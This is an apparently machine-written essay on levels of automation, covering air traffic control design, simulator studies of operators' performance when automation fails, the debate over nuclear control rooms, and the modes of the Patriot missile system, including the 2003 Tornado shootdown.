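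Rule-based tasks can be candidates for automation if their rules are well tested, but the machine must also recognise which rule applies. A route planner with no data about an accident will follow its rules correctly and still choose the wrong route. For knowledge-based tasks, Cummings wanted the computer to search and filter while a person judged. Her example is the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines failed. The captain chose the river, and the flight computers then held the plane in a glide that pilots find difficult to maintain.

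On this view, the simplest machines get the most freedom and the cleverest get the least, which fits the thermostat and MYCIN. But part of the argument is out of date. Cummings considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers for the time being, and language models now handle many problems for which nobody wrote a rule. MYCIN had already made the distinction between rules and knowledge less clear, since it turned specialists' knowledge into rules and then matched the specialists' performance. Computers' inability to reason this way is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to keep a person in charge of such decisions. Her questions about sensors and uncertainty have held up better, because they concern the conditions of the task and apply to any method.

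The X-15 crash fits the classification badly. The machine failed at damping the aircraft's wobble, a clear case of skill-based work, while the people failed at the knowledge-based work of recognising from scattered warnings that the flight should end. Both failures began with an electrical fault that put the aircraft outside the conditions its designers had planned for. The MH-96 lacked a limit on its operating domain, such as a circuit to disconnect it whenever the control surfaces had been moving at full speed for more than a moment. With that circuit, Adams would not have had to remember to switch the autopilot off.

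## Air traffic control rated function by function

A controller handling high-altitude traffic has to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart, unless they are at safely different heights. Computers have done part of this job without human approval for decades. They combine the radar returns, work out where each aircraft is and put a label beside it on the screen. But when two aircraft are heading for the same place, the controller usually picks the turn and gives it to the pilot by radio.

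The radar processing at this workstation belongs at level 7 or above and the choice of a turn at level 1, so no single level can describe the whole workstation, just as none could describe SUPERMAN's arm. Most of the ten levels also don't apply to working out an aircraft's position, because that task involves no list of options, no recommendation and nothing to veto.

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) treats the ten levels as one scale. It was written by a panel that advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The panel found that automation had mostly taken over routine data work, such as gathering and updating data, while control remained largely manual. It thought most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1, but it saw no such easy answer for a complex system.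 The panel's second report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), replaced the single scale with three, for information, decisions and carrying out those decisions.

### Four functions

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens all served on that panel. In their 2000 paper, which also shortened the ten-level list, they split the handling of information into acquisition and analysis. That gives four functions, which roughly follow how a person senses, interprets, chooses and acts. Each function has its own level of automation, so a machine can be high on one and low on another.

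| Function | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The controller asks each pilot for a position. | The computer collects every position and sorts out the relevant ones. |
| Analysing information | The controller projects the flight paths mentally. | The computer predicts the paths and marks the pairs that will come too close. |
| Selecting a decision | The controller thinks of a manoeuvre. | The computer chooses the manoeuvre. |
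| Carrying it out | The controller speaks the instruction. | The computer transmits it to the aircraft. |

The ten-level list fits only the third row. The National Research Council panel rated the automation of information by six features instead: filtering data, sending it to the people who need it, transforming it, estimating confidence in it, checking one sensor against another, and understanding what a user asks for. Transforming data could mean using two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to calculate the time until they meet. A system that does well on all six features has the highest level. The panel rated the carrying out of a decision as either manual or automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed a range, and gave the example of a photocopier that can leave the sorting to its user, or sort, collate and staple the pages itself.

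With separate ratings, a designer can give a controller far better information without taking away any authority over the aircraft. The functions are not fully independent, though. A screen that hides irrelevant traffic instead of greying it out rules out some decisions before the controller can consider them. An error in the first function also spreads to the others. The panel described a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after a sensor problem affected its satellite navigation. The system slowly steered the ship off course, and the crew did not check other sources that would have shown their position.

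### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed an order of work for designers:

1. Choose what to automate, and identify which of the four functions the machine would take over.
2. Propose a level for each of those functions.
3. Predict or measure the effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, reliance on the machine and manual skill. If the effect is bad, change the level and check again.
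4. Check the surviving design against the machine's reliability and the cost of its errors.
5. Settle on a level, or a range of acceptable levels, and repeat the process as evidence comes in.

Workload is part of step 3 because automation doesn't always reduce it. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, warns of cockpit systems that relieve pilots during the quiet cruise but give them more to do around take-off and landing. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The National Research Council panel thought people remember a change better when they have made it themselves, so displaying the machine's actions would not be enough to maintain situation awareness.

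Reliability comes after the effects on people because a designer who started with reliability might approve a machine without considering its operator. A very reliable machine can make its operator worse at catching failures, because they happen so rarely.

The reliability figure is also somewhat doubtful. The panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a backhoe would cut the power to New York's approach control facility. Software is even harder to assess, because a program that works on two similar inputs can fail on one between them. Parasuraman and colleagues defined risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability, so the risk estimate is unreliable if the probability estimate is. Even then, a designer can often tell that one kind of error would be far more serious than another.

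### A conflict eight minutes away

Take a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft and proposes a turn. Two aircraft are at the same height, each flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and is 62 miles from the point where their paths cross. The other is heading north and is 66 miles from it. After t minutes the distance between them is

D = √((62 − 8t)² + (66 − 8t)²)

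The two aircraft would be closest at t = 8, at 2.8 miles apart, when the eastbound one is two miles past the crossing and the northbound one is two miles short of it.

Predictions get less certain further into the future, so the tool needs a wider margin than the legal five miles. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, lists the margins for a system under development at Maastricht, a centre that controls the upper airspace over part of north-west Europe. The system must keep aircraft five miles apart now, six miles one minute ahead and eight miles eight minutes ahead. By that standard, 2.8 miles is a conflict. If the northbound aircraft turns ten degrees left now, it will pass behind the other with nearly 11 miles to spare. The tool proposes this turn, and the controller decides whether to use it.

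| Function | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | The computer collects and combines the radar and flight-plan data without a request. |
| Analysing information | High | It predicts both paths and calculates the gap. Showing its confidence in the prediction would raise the rating further. |
| Selecting a decision | Level 4 | It recommends one turn, which the controller can ignore. |
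| Carrying it out | Low | The controller speaks the instruction to the pilot. |

The tool does well on workload because it takes over projecting several flight paths through space and time, a task the panel thought controllers do poorly. It may also improve situation awareness, since the controller can see the conflict earlier. But a controller who gets used to accepting the turns it suggests may stop looking at the rest of the traffic. The panel expected controllers with such tools to get worse at projecting paths mentally. It thought they might get better at resolving conflicts, because they would have better information, so their skill could improve overall.

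False alarms are a bigger problem than they first appear. The panel illustrated this with a warning system that catches 99.9 percent of dangerous events and gives a false alarm in 5.9 percent of safe ones. If one event in a thousand is dangerous, the chance that a given alarm is true is

P = (0.999 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.059 × 0.999) ≈ 0.017

Out of 100,000 pairs of aircraft, 100 would be in danger, and the system would catch nearly all of them. It would also raise about 5,900 false alarms, or 59 for every true one. At level 4, a false alarm takes some of the controller's attention and perhaps leads to an unnecessary turn. At level 7, the computer would turn an aircraft for every false alarm, and some of those turns could create new conflicts. Such a system would be unacceptable if it acted alone. It might be worth having as an adviser, although controllers would soon be tempted to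 ignore it.

The designer might next consider letting the controller send the proposed turn to the cockpit by pressing one key. This would save time but make it easier to approve a turn without thinking. The National Research Council panel advised against automatic transmission when the computer narrows the choice to a few options, especially when it suggests only one. If controllers have to speak the instruction or enter it by hand, they are more likely to review it first. On this advice, the fourth function should stay manual because the third is now more automated, so the designer cannot set the four levels independently.

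### Low-risk and high-risk decisions

The panel recommended a high level of decision automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. Its example was the handoff, in which responsibility for an aircraft passes from one controller to the next. The consequences of a handoff are easy to predict, and a mistake does relatively little harm. Many controllers distrusted automatic handoffs at first but accepted them once they saw how much work the automation saved.

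An instruction to an aircraft is riskier, since the pilot may be unable to follow it or may follow it wrongly. For decisions like this, the panel said automation should go no further than "suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative", which is level 4. It left higher levels open, but anyone proposing one would have to show that the design prevented the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork, and that controllers could recover from a failure.

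The panel started from the premise, set out in the National Research Council summary, that a controller must be able to step in when the automation fails. Safety then depends on how far the time available exceeds the time the controller needs. Suppose the conflict tool stops working without warning, and the controller notices the two aircraft five minutes into the example. They will then be just over two and a half minutes from coming within five miles of each other. In that time the controller has to understand the situation, choose a turn and tell the pilot, and the aircraft has to turn far enough. A controller who is out of practice, or has not been following the traffic, needs longer. If the airline industry has used the automation to fit more aircraft into the same sky, the controller also has less time and fewer safe directions in which to turn an aircraft.

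This is a convincing account of how a failure could become a collision, but the panel had little data on how large the effects would be. It called its recovery-time curve hypothetical and admitted that nobody knew how fast controllers' skills would fade. Much of its evidence came from cockpits. The argument justifies caution about levels above 4 but doesn't show that the danger starts exactly at level 4. Simulator experiments have since tested parts of the argument.

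The FAA adopted the limit in its 2003 standard as something designers "should" follow, but left out the panel's conditions for going above level 4. However, another part of the standard requires that people still be able to recover safely from emergencies.

Both versions tie the level to the kind of decision, which is too simple. The same ten-degree turn carries much less risk in an empty sky than at rush hour. The panel had made the same point about equipment, noting that losing the radar matters far less at three in the morning than at a busy time.

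Maastricht's plan follows from that point. The centre's existing aids could only detect conflicts. The *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that runs the centre, describes a future system that would propose the best solutions to controllers and carry them out itself in some conditions, such as night traffic. Hendrickx describes two ways of reaching full automation. One gives the computer more and more functions in all traffic, which leads through a stage in which controllers only monitor a machine that makes most of the decisions. The other fully automates simple traffic first, then gradually widens the range of traffic covered. Maastricht chose the second, with the computer assisting controllers in complex traffic.

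The second way is better because people don't have to watch a machine for long periods in case it fails, which the panel thought they would do badly. It relies on an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system may run by itself. Somebody has to define "simple" traffic precisely, and the system has to recognise when traffic no longer meets the definition. Controllers also lose the practice they used to get on easy traffic, which Hendrickx hopes to offset with more simulator time. The organisation behind the system takes on more of the legal liability, and the question in a legal case shifts from whether an operator was negligent to whether the product was defective.

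Europe intends to go beyond the panel's limit eventually. The *Automation roadmap* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that coordinates the modernisation of European air traffic management, uses its own scale. The target for 2035 is level 2, at which the computer proposes the best solution and the human has the final say. This is close to level 4 on the ten-level list. By 2045, the computer is to run certain phases of flight at the roadmap's level 4, with a person supervising. A system at that level will suggest returning to a lower one when it is about to leave its planned conditions. The controller would then take over just as the traffic became difficult, so the panel's concern about recovery time would apply in full.

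In the United States, recent effort has gone into information and advice. In September 2026 the FAA launched SMART, which combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). These managers plan the flow of traffic, while controllers direct individual aircraft. SMART gives the managers recommendations, according to the FAA press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. By 12 November it covered all 22 US en route centres, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight (Ryan 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Those concerns are reasonable even for a system that only advises, because if managers usually accept its advice, an error could delay flights across the country.

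### Where the divisions blur

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their four functions simplify how people work and overlap in time. A controller may already have a turn in mind while looking for information that would rule it out. The functions also overlap in the conflict tool, which has to predict the paths again for every turn it checks. Suppose its screen shaded the headings that would lead to a conflict. One rater could call this a high level of analysis, because the computer is only showing the consequences of each heading. Another could call it level 3 for decisions, because the computer has narrowed the options. Both would be right, and the National Research Council's limit would allow the display under either rating.

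Deciding and carrying out are harder to separate. The ten-level list already includes some carrying out, because at level 5 the computer executes its suggestion if the person approves. Yet the National Research Council panel treated a suggested turn that the controller sends with one key as a suggestion with automatic transmission, which leaves the decision at level 4. The controller does the same thing in both cases, so a designer could describe the same system as within the panel's limit or just over it.

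The model also does not prescribe what to automate, as "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" states. The paper offers it as a guide to the questions a designer should ask. The model gives no weights for the answers, so it cannot determine whether a large drop in workload is worth a small loss of skill. A centre that is short of staff and a centre that has just had a near miss could both follow the procedure correctly and choose different levels for the same tool.

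## Simulator experiments on operators at different levels

The National Research Council panel set its limit at level 4 because it expected controllers to lose vigilance and skill with more automation. If the panel was right, a machine's level should predict how well its operator performs, both when the machine works normally and when it fails. Psychologists have tested this in simulators since the 1990s and still disagree about whether it does.

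### What automation leaves for the operator

The reasoning predates most of the experiments. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In a power station or chemical plant, the rest is mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought both tasks were harder than they looked.

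An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new value with very few actions. When a beginner tries, the output swings above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. The expert also takes over when something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from a machine within seconds has no time for that. Researchers now call this problem a loss of situation awareness and describe the operator as "out of the loop".

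Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people lose attention when little happens. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the readings, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and using more information than a person can, no person can check those decisions in real time.

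Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies rather than set responses. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get so little practice at work.

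She also sorted failures by how fast they develop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops in seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Manual shutdown is suitable when the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. These rules base the permitted autonomy on the time available and don't refer to levels of automation.

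Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial plants, memory and attention, and her account of the operator's position is convincing. But she did not compare different levels of automation, so we can't tell from her argument whether a machine at level 6 harms its operator more than one at level 4.

### Which function the computer takes over

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared levels of automation by having thirty people work on a simulated control task in which the situation kept changing. They divided the task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each level assigned these functions differently to the person, the computer or both. The automation failed several times, and they measured how well people recovered.

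During normal operation, operators benefited most when the computer implemented the decisions. After a failure, however, they recovered less well if they had not been implementing the decisions themselves. When the computer selected the option, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance was only slightly better.

Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer both generated options than when either generated them alone. One might have expected a result in between, since sharing a function looks like a compromise between manual and automatic. Bainbridge describes an earlier experiment in which a computer's help also made things worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Similar extra work may explain the result here.

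Performance in this experiment therefore depended on which function the computer took over and whether the automation was working at the time. It did not rise or fall steadily as the computer did more.

### Three aids for a space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system controlled the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until one of nine faults occurred. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide reading every minute.

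One group had no help, and each of the others had one of three aids:

- The first aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The second also listed the actions to take.
- The third named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out if the student confirmed.

The second aid is at level 4 on the ten-level list and the third is at level 5. The first has no clear place on the list, because it only analyses information.

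The aids improved performance and reduced workload by amounts that depended on how much they automated. When the aid broke down, only the students who had used the third aid had trouble going back to managing faults manually.

The aids could also give a wrong diagnosis, and some students accepted it, about equally with all three aids. In earlier experiments with much the same task, between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking the readings that would have exposed it. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, some people opened the right readings and still did not notice that they contradicted the diagnosis.

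In this experiment, the level of automation mattered when the machine broke down but not when it gave a wrong answer. After a breakdown, the operator knows that the machine has stopped and needs the skill to take over. When the machine gives a wrong answer, it still seems to be working, so the operator has to be suspicious enough to check.

Another experiment on a similar task even favoured the higher level. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz and others compared a level 4 aid, which recommended actions, with a level 6 aid, which carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the level 6 aid did better after it failed, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the result is hard to interpret, because the level 6 aid allowed a fixed time for the veto and so the two groups worked under different time pressure.

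### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. Some varied the level within one function, and others varied which functions the machine performed. To compare them, the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises with both the level and how late the machine takes part in the chain from sensing to acting. Manual work ranked 0, the least automated of the other conditions 1, and so on.

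Some machines cannot be ranked in this way because nobody has a scale for weighing a higher level of automation against help at a later stage. For example, an air traffic centre might have to choose between an excellent display of coming conflicts, which has the higher level, and a crude tool that suggests turns, which helps at a later stage. Designers regularly face such choices, but none of the 18 experiments involved one.

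The team then ranked the conditions by outcome, treating two of them as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. In the version that allows for ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / √(N₁N₂)

C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated one has the higher outcome, and D is the number in which it has the lower outcome. N₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and N₂ is the number that differ in outcome. τ is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher outcome and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

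Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do significantly worse after a failure only if they have been using the most automated one. There are three pairs. The most automated aid comes out worse in two of them, and the third pair is a tie, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. This is the score that Manzey's space capsule experiment received for the return to manual work. Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

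| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Main task, after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance when people had to take over. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation was also weakly associated with lower workload, though two experiments found a strong increase instead.

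These averages measure how consistently the results point one way, not how large the effect is. An aid that slows recovery by a second scores the same as one that slows it by ten minutes, if both differences are statistically significant. A small experiment that misses a real effect scores zero. The method also misses effects that do not rise or fall steadily as automation increases. Endsley and Kaber's experiment scored almost zero for performance after a failure, although they had found that taking people out of implementation harmed recovery. It also counted as one of the two experiments in which workload rose with automation, which is hard to reconcile with the lower workload they reported when the computer selected the options.

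Five of the eleven experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. Some researchers measured awareness directly, for example by pausing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking operators what was going on. Others inferred a loss from mistakes such as following wrong advice, but a loss inferred from a mistake cannot then be used to explain that mistake.

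Onnasch's team also looked for the point where the losses grow. Six of the experiments compared machines that only supply or analyse information with machines that also help to select an action. The average across these six was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team explained this by arguing that people who choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They advised designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. They also doubted the popular rule that a medium amount of automation is best, because each increase seemed to have some drawback.

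The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual work after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. In one of them, the space capsule experiment, the losses began with the aid that carried out the actions, one step later than the boundary the team proposed. That difference matters to a designer, because level 4 is already too high for someone who may have to take over if the losses begin when a machine recommends an action, whereas the National Research Council's limit is about right if they begin when the machine carries it out.

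### Licensed crews at a simulated reactor

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours before. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies control room crews at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results should not guide the design of a nuclear control room. They identified four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not relied only on students. Military staff routing drones did worse with more automation, even in normal operation. A second military experiment and one with air traffic controllers scored zero on every measure. Only airline pilots did better as automation increased.

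Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with pilots is also a problem for Jamieson and Skraaning's case. The crews had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid identified the kind of icing, and the other also recommended a response. Manzey and colleagues report that when the information was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and that the aid with recommendations hurt their performance more. These professionals, working in a full simulator, showed both sides of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning's table records only the benefit, because its columns for failures cover the return to manual work and not wrong advice.

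Their own main evidence is Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. It uses an experiment from 2002, in which eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. They used a computer system that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. Each crew worked with four degrees of automation, one in each of four versions of a scenario:

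1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The right response was to close a second valve that blocked the same line.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant brought the relief system into use. The crew had to close the blocking valve quickly to prevent a sharp fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
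3. The reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system and its stuck valve once more.

The trade-off predicts that crews with more automation would have less situation awareness and cope worse with the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning found that automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload, and that situation awareness rose with automation. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), give the size of the effect on situation awareness as 0.30, meaning that the degree of automation accounted for about 30 percent of the relevant variation.

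As automation increased, operators reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures (effect size 0.20) and poorer cooperation with the machine (0.41). The slides list the difficulty ratings as support for the trade-off.

The slides describe two more experiments. In a 2002 study with a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who had never seen such a system stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the scores, recordings and interviews for signs that anyone had fallen out of the loop, and found 17 probable cases.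 After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses had not occurred. However, the study did not compare the system with a less automated one, so designers cannot use it to determine what is lost at the higher level.

### Whether the nuclear test was fair

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the trade-off, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They first objected that a valve had failed while the procedure system, the aid being tested, still worked. A working aid may well help people deal with broken equipment, they argued, so a proper test would have the aid itself stop or suggest a wrong step.

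Mica Endsley otherwise sided with Wickens in a 2024 commentary but disagreed on this point, because many real automation failures start in the equipment that the automation controls. The stuck valve also kept the procedure system from moving to its next step. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, used three aviation incidents to argue that the usual definition of automation failure was too narrow. They are right that an operator has to cope with the loss of help whatever caused it. But a system that stalls alerts the crew to a problem, while one that recommends the wrong step with no sign of uncertainty does not. The nuclear result therefore can't be extended to wrong advice, which is the failure that misled the pilots.

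A second objection concerned the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important certain plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or shut. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario the crew may have worked out what they had missed earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that stopping the simulator to ask questions disturbs the work, and that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for process control. Both replies may be true, but the rise in awareness is still the least secure of their findings, because the measure they used might have missed a loss.

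The small number of crews also limited what the experiment could detect. In a comparison of just two degrees of automation across eight crews, a difference would have to be slightly larger than the standard deviation of the differences between crews to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. That is a large effect, so a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). That makes a large loss in this kind of work unlikely, but a small one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

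Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the beneficial half of the trade-off. They added that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings. The pair replied that people may dislike a machine simply because it is new to them. That is possible, but a designer would be unwise to ignore licensed operators who say a system makes their job harder, even if they still do the job well.

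Endsley also reexamined the other experiments with few or no students. The drone study had six participants and the second military study had three in each condition, so their zeros are weak evidence. The 20 air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven (p = 0.14). The ranking method also scored this difference as zero.

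Her strongest evidence came from outside the laboratory, in a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She classed 58 percent of them as cases in which the crew was out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. The list shows that the problem occurs among experienced professionals, but not how often, because it omits flights on which a crew noticed the fault and recovered, or on which automation prevented an accident. It also doesn't compare levels of automation.

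Endsley argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments without it do not refute it. That is a fair reply to the claim that the effect never occurs in complex work. But a designer choosing between level 4 and level 6 needs to know how much the probability changes, and cannot estimate that from the accident list or the rank correlations. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to real work settings is an open question.

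The benefits of automation have better support. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that workload in a complex control environment fell as automation rose, during both normal and disrupted running. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. A middle level gave much of the benefit and might be cheaper and simpler to build.

### Kaber's critique

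David Kaber, who had helped design the 1999 experiment, questioned in 2018 what such research had achieved. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, his article opened a special issue of a human factors journal on whether research methods were keeping up with automated vehicles. Kaber found the experimental results inconsistent and suspected that the models behind the levels did not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He proposed refining the levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) repeats the argument that designers need descriptions of how people actually respond to each level, from which researchers could build more detailed frameworks. He thought the existing levels were useful enough to keep until something better came along.

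Wickens was more confident, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the trade-off model in some places and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agrees with Kaber and calls for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and field observation.

Jamieson and Skraaning thought that refining the levels would not help if the concept was faulty. They added that finer levels would need even more data on human performance, and researchers had failed to collect enough for the coarse ones. They also reported that practitioners had tried levels and given them up. Several airlines had written policies that ranked flight-deck automation in a simple hierarchy. They dropped the ranking after some experience, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other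 features in many ways that have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Jamieson and Skraaning had met the same difficulty in a 1998 experiment. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had designed six scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation. Years later, the pair tried to confirm the classification from records of the simulator's controllers, interlocks and automatic programs. They counted how often each device acted, how long it ran and how often an operator took over from it. Depending on how they combined these figures, they could justify almost any classification, but they could not reproduce the experts' classification.

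This is good evidence against assigning one level to a whole control room or flight deck, but weaker evidence against assigning levels to single decisions, which was the 1978 table's only purpose. Jamieson and Skraaning considered using a separate scale for each function, but feared that this would only describe each particular case and give designers no general predictions. The lack of general predictions would be a serious problem for a theory of human performance, but would matter less to an engineer who only wants to record who approves what.

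Even the defenders do not think that only the level matters. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats it as one design choice among several, along with which functions to automate and when the level should change. NASA slides present the trade-off as established, but add that transparency, which helps the operator understand what the machine is doing, can reduce the losses when the machine fails. If so, operators of two machines at the same level can be very differently prepared for a failure, depending on the machines' displays.

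Sheridan doubts that allocating functions between people and machines can become a science. Jamieson and Skraaning borrow his comparison with a bridge builder, who has to start from subjective intuitions before using objective tools. For a control room, the closest equivalent to those tools is a trial with its future operators in which the machine sometimes stops and sometimes gives a wrong answer.

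## Patriot missile batteries and the Pentagon's rejection of autonomy levels

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Its two operating modes correspond closely to levels 5 and 6, so it is a practical example of the difference between a machine that needs a person's consent and one that a person can only veto. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In both cases the computer was still running but produced a wrong answer, the kind of failure that people in the simulator experiments often missed.

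### Consent and veto in one weapon

A battery's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object from its flight path and other signs. The crew can add what they know from elsewhere before anyone fires. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the two modes as follows:

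| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the object | The computer | The computer |
| What leads to a launch | An operator authorises it | The computer fires unless an operator halts it |
| What happens if nobody responds | No launch | A launch |
| Level for the launch decision | 5 | 6 |

Classification is at level 7 in both modes, because the computer does it without approval and then displays the result. An operator who approves a launch is therefore usually accepting the computer's classification.

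Level 6 can also overstate the crew's control in automatic mode. Patriot meets the 1978 standard of "plenty of time" to stop the action only if the crew can find out soon enough whether the target is hostile. If they can't, the mode works much like level 7, except that an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system, Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an attack, and in a nuclear war the United States would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Hawley's early studies found its rules too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning they worked poorly in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the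 automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to direct each step. The Army left the war confident in the mode, then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but his warning had no effect.

### A Tornado on its way home

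Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

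The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had obeyed the rules for self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered threats in general and gave little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists other factors that contributed:

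- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. A Tornado starting its descent met them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted IFF code, but it did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
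- The planners who set the route home had not taken the Patriot positions into account.

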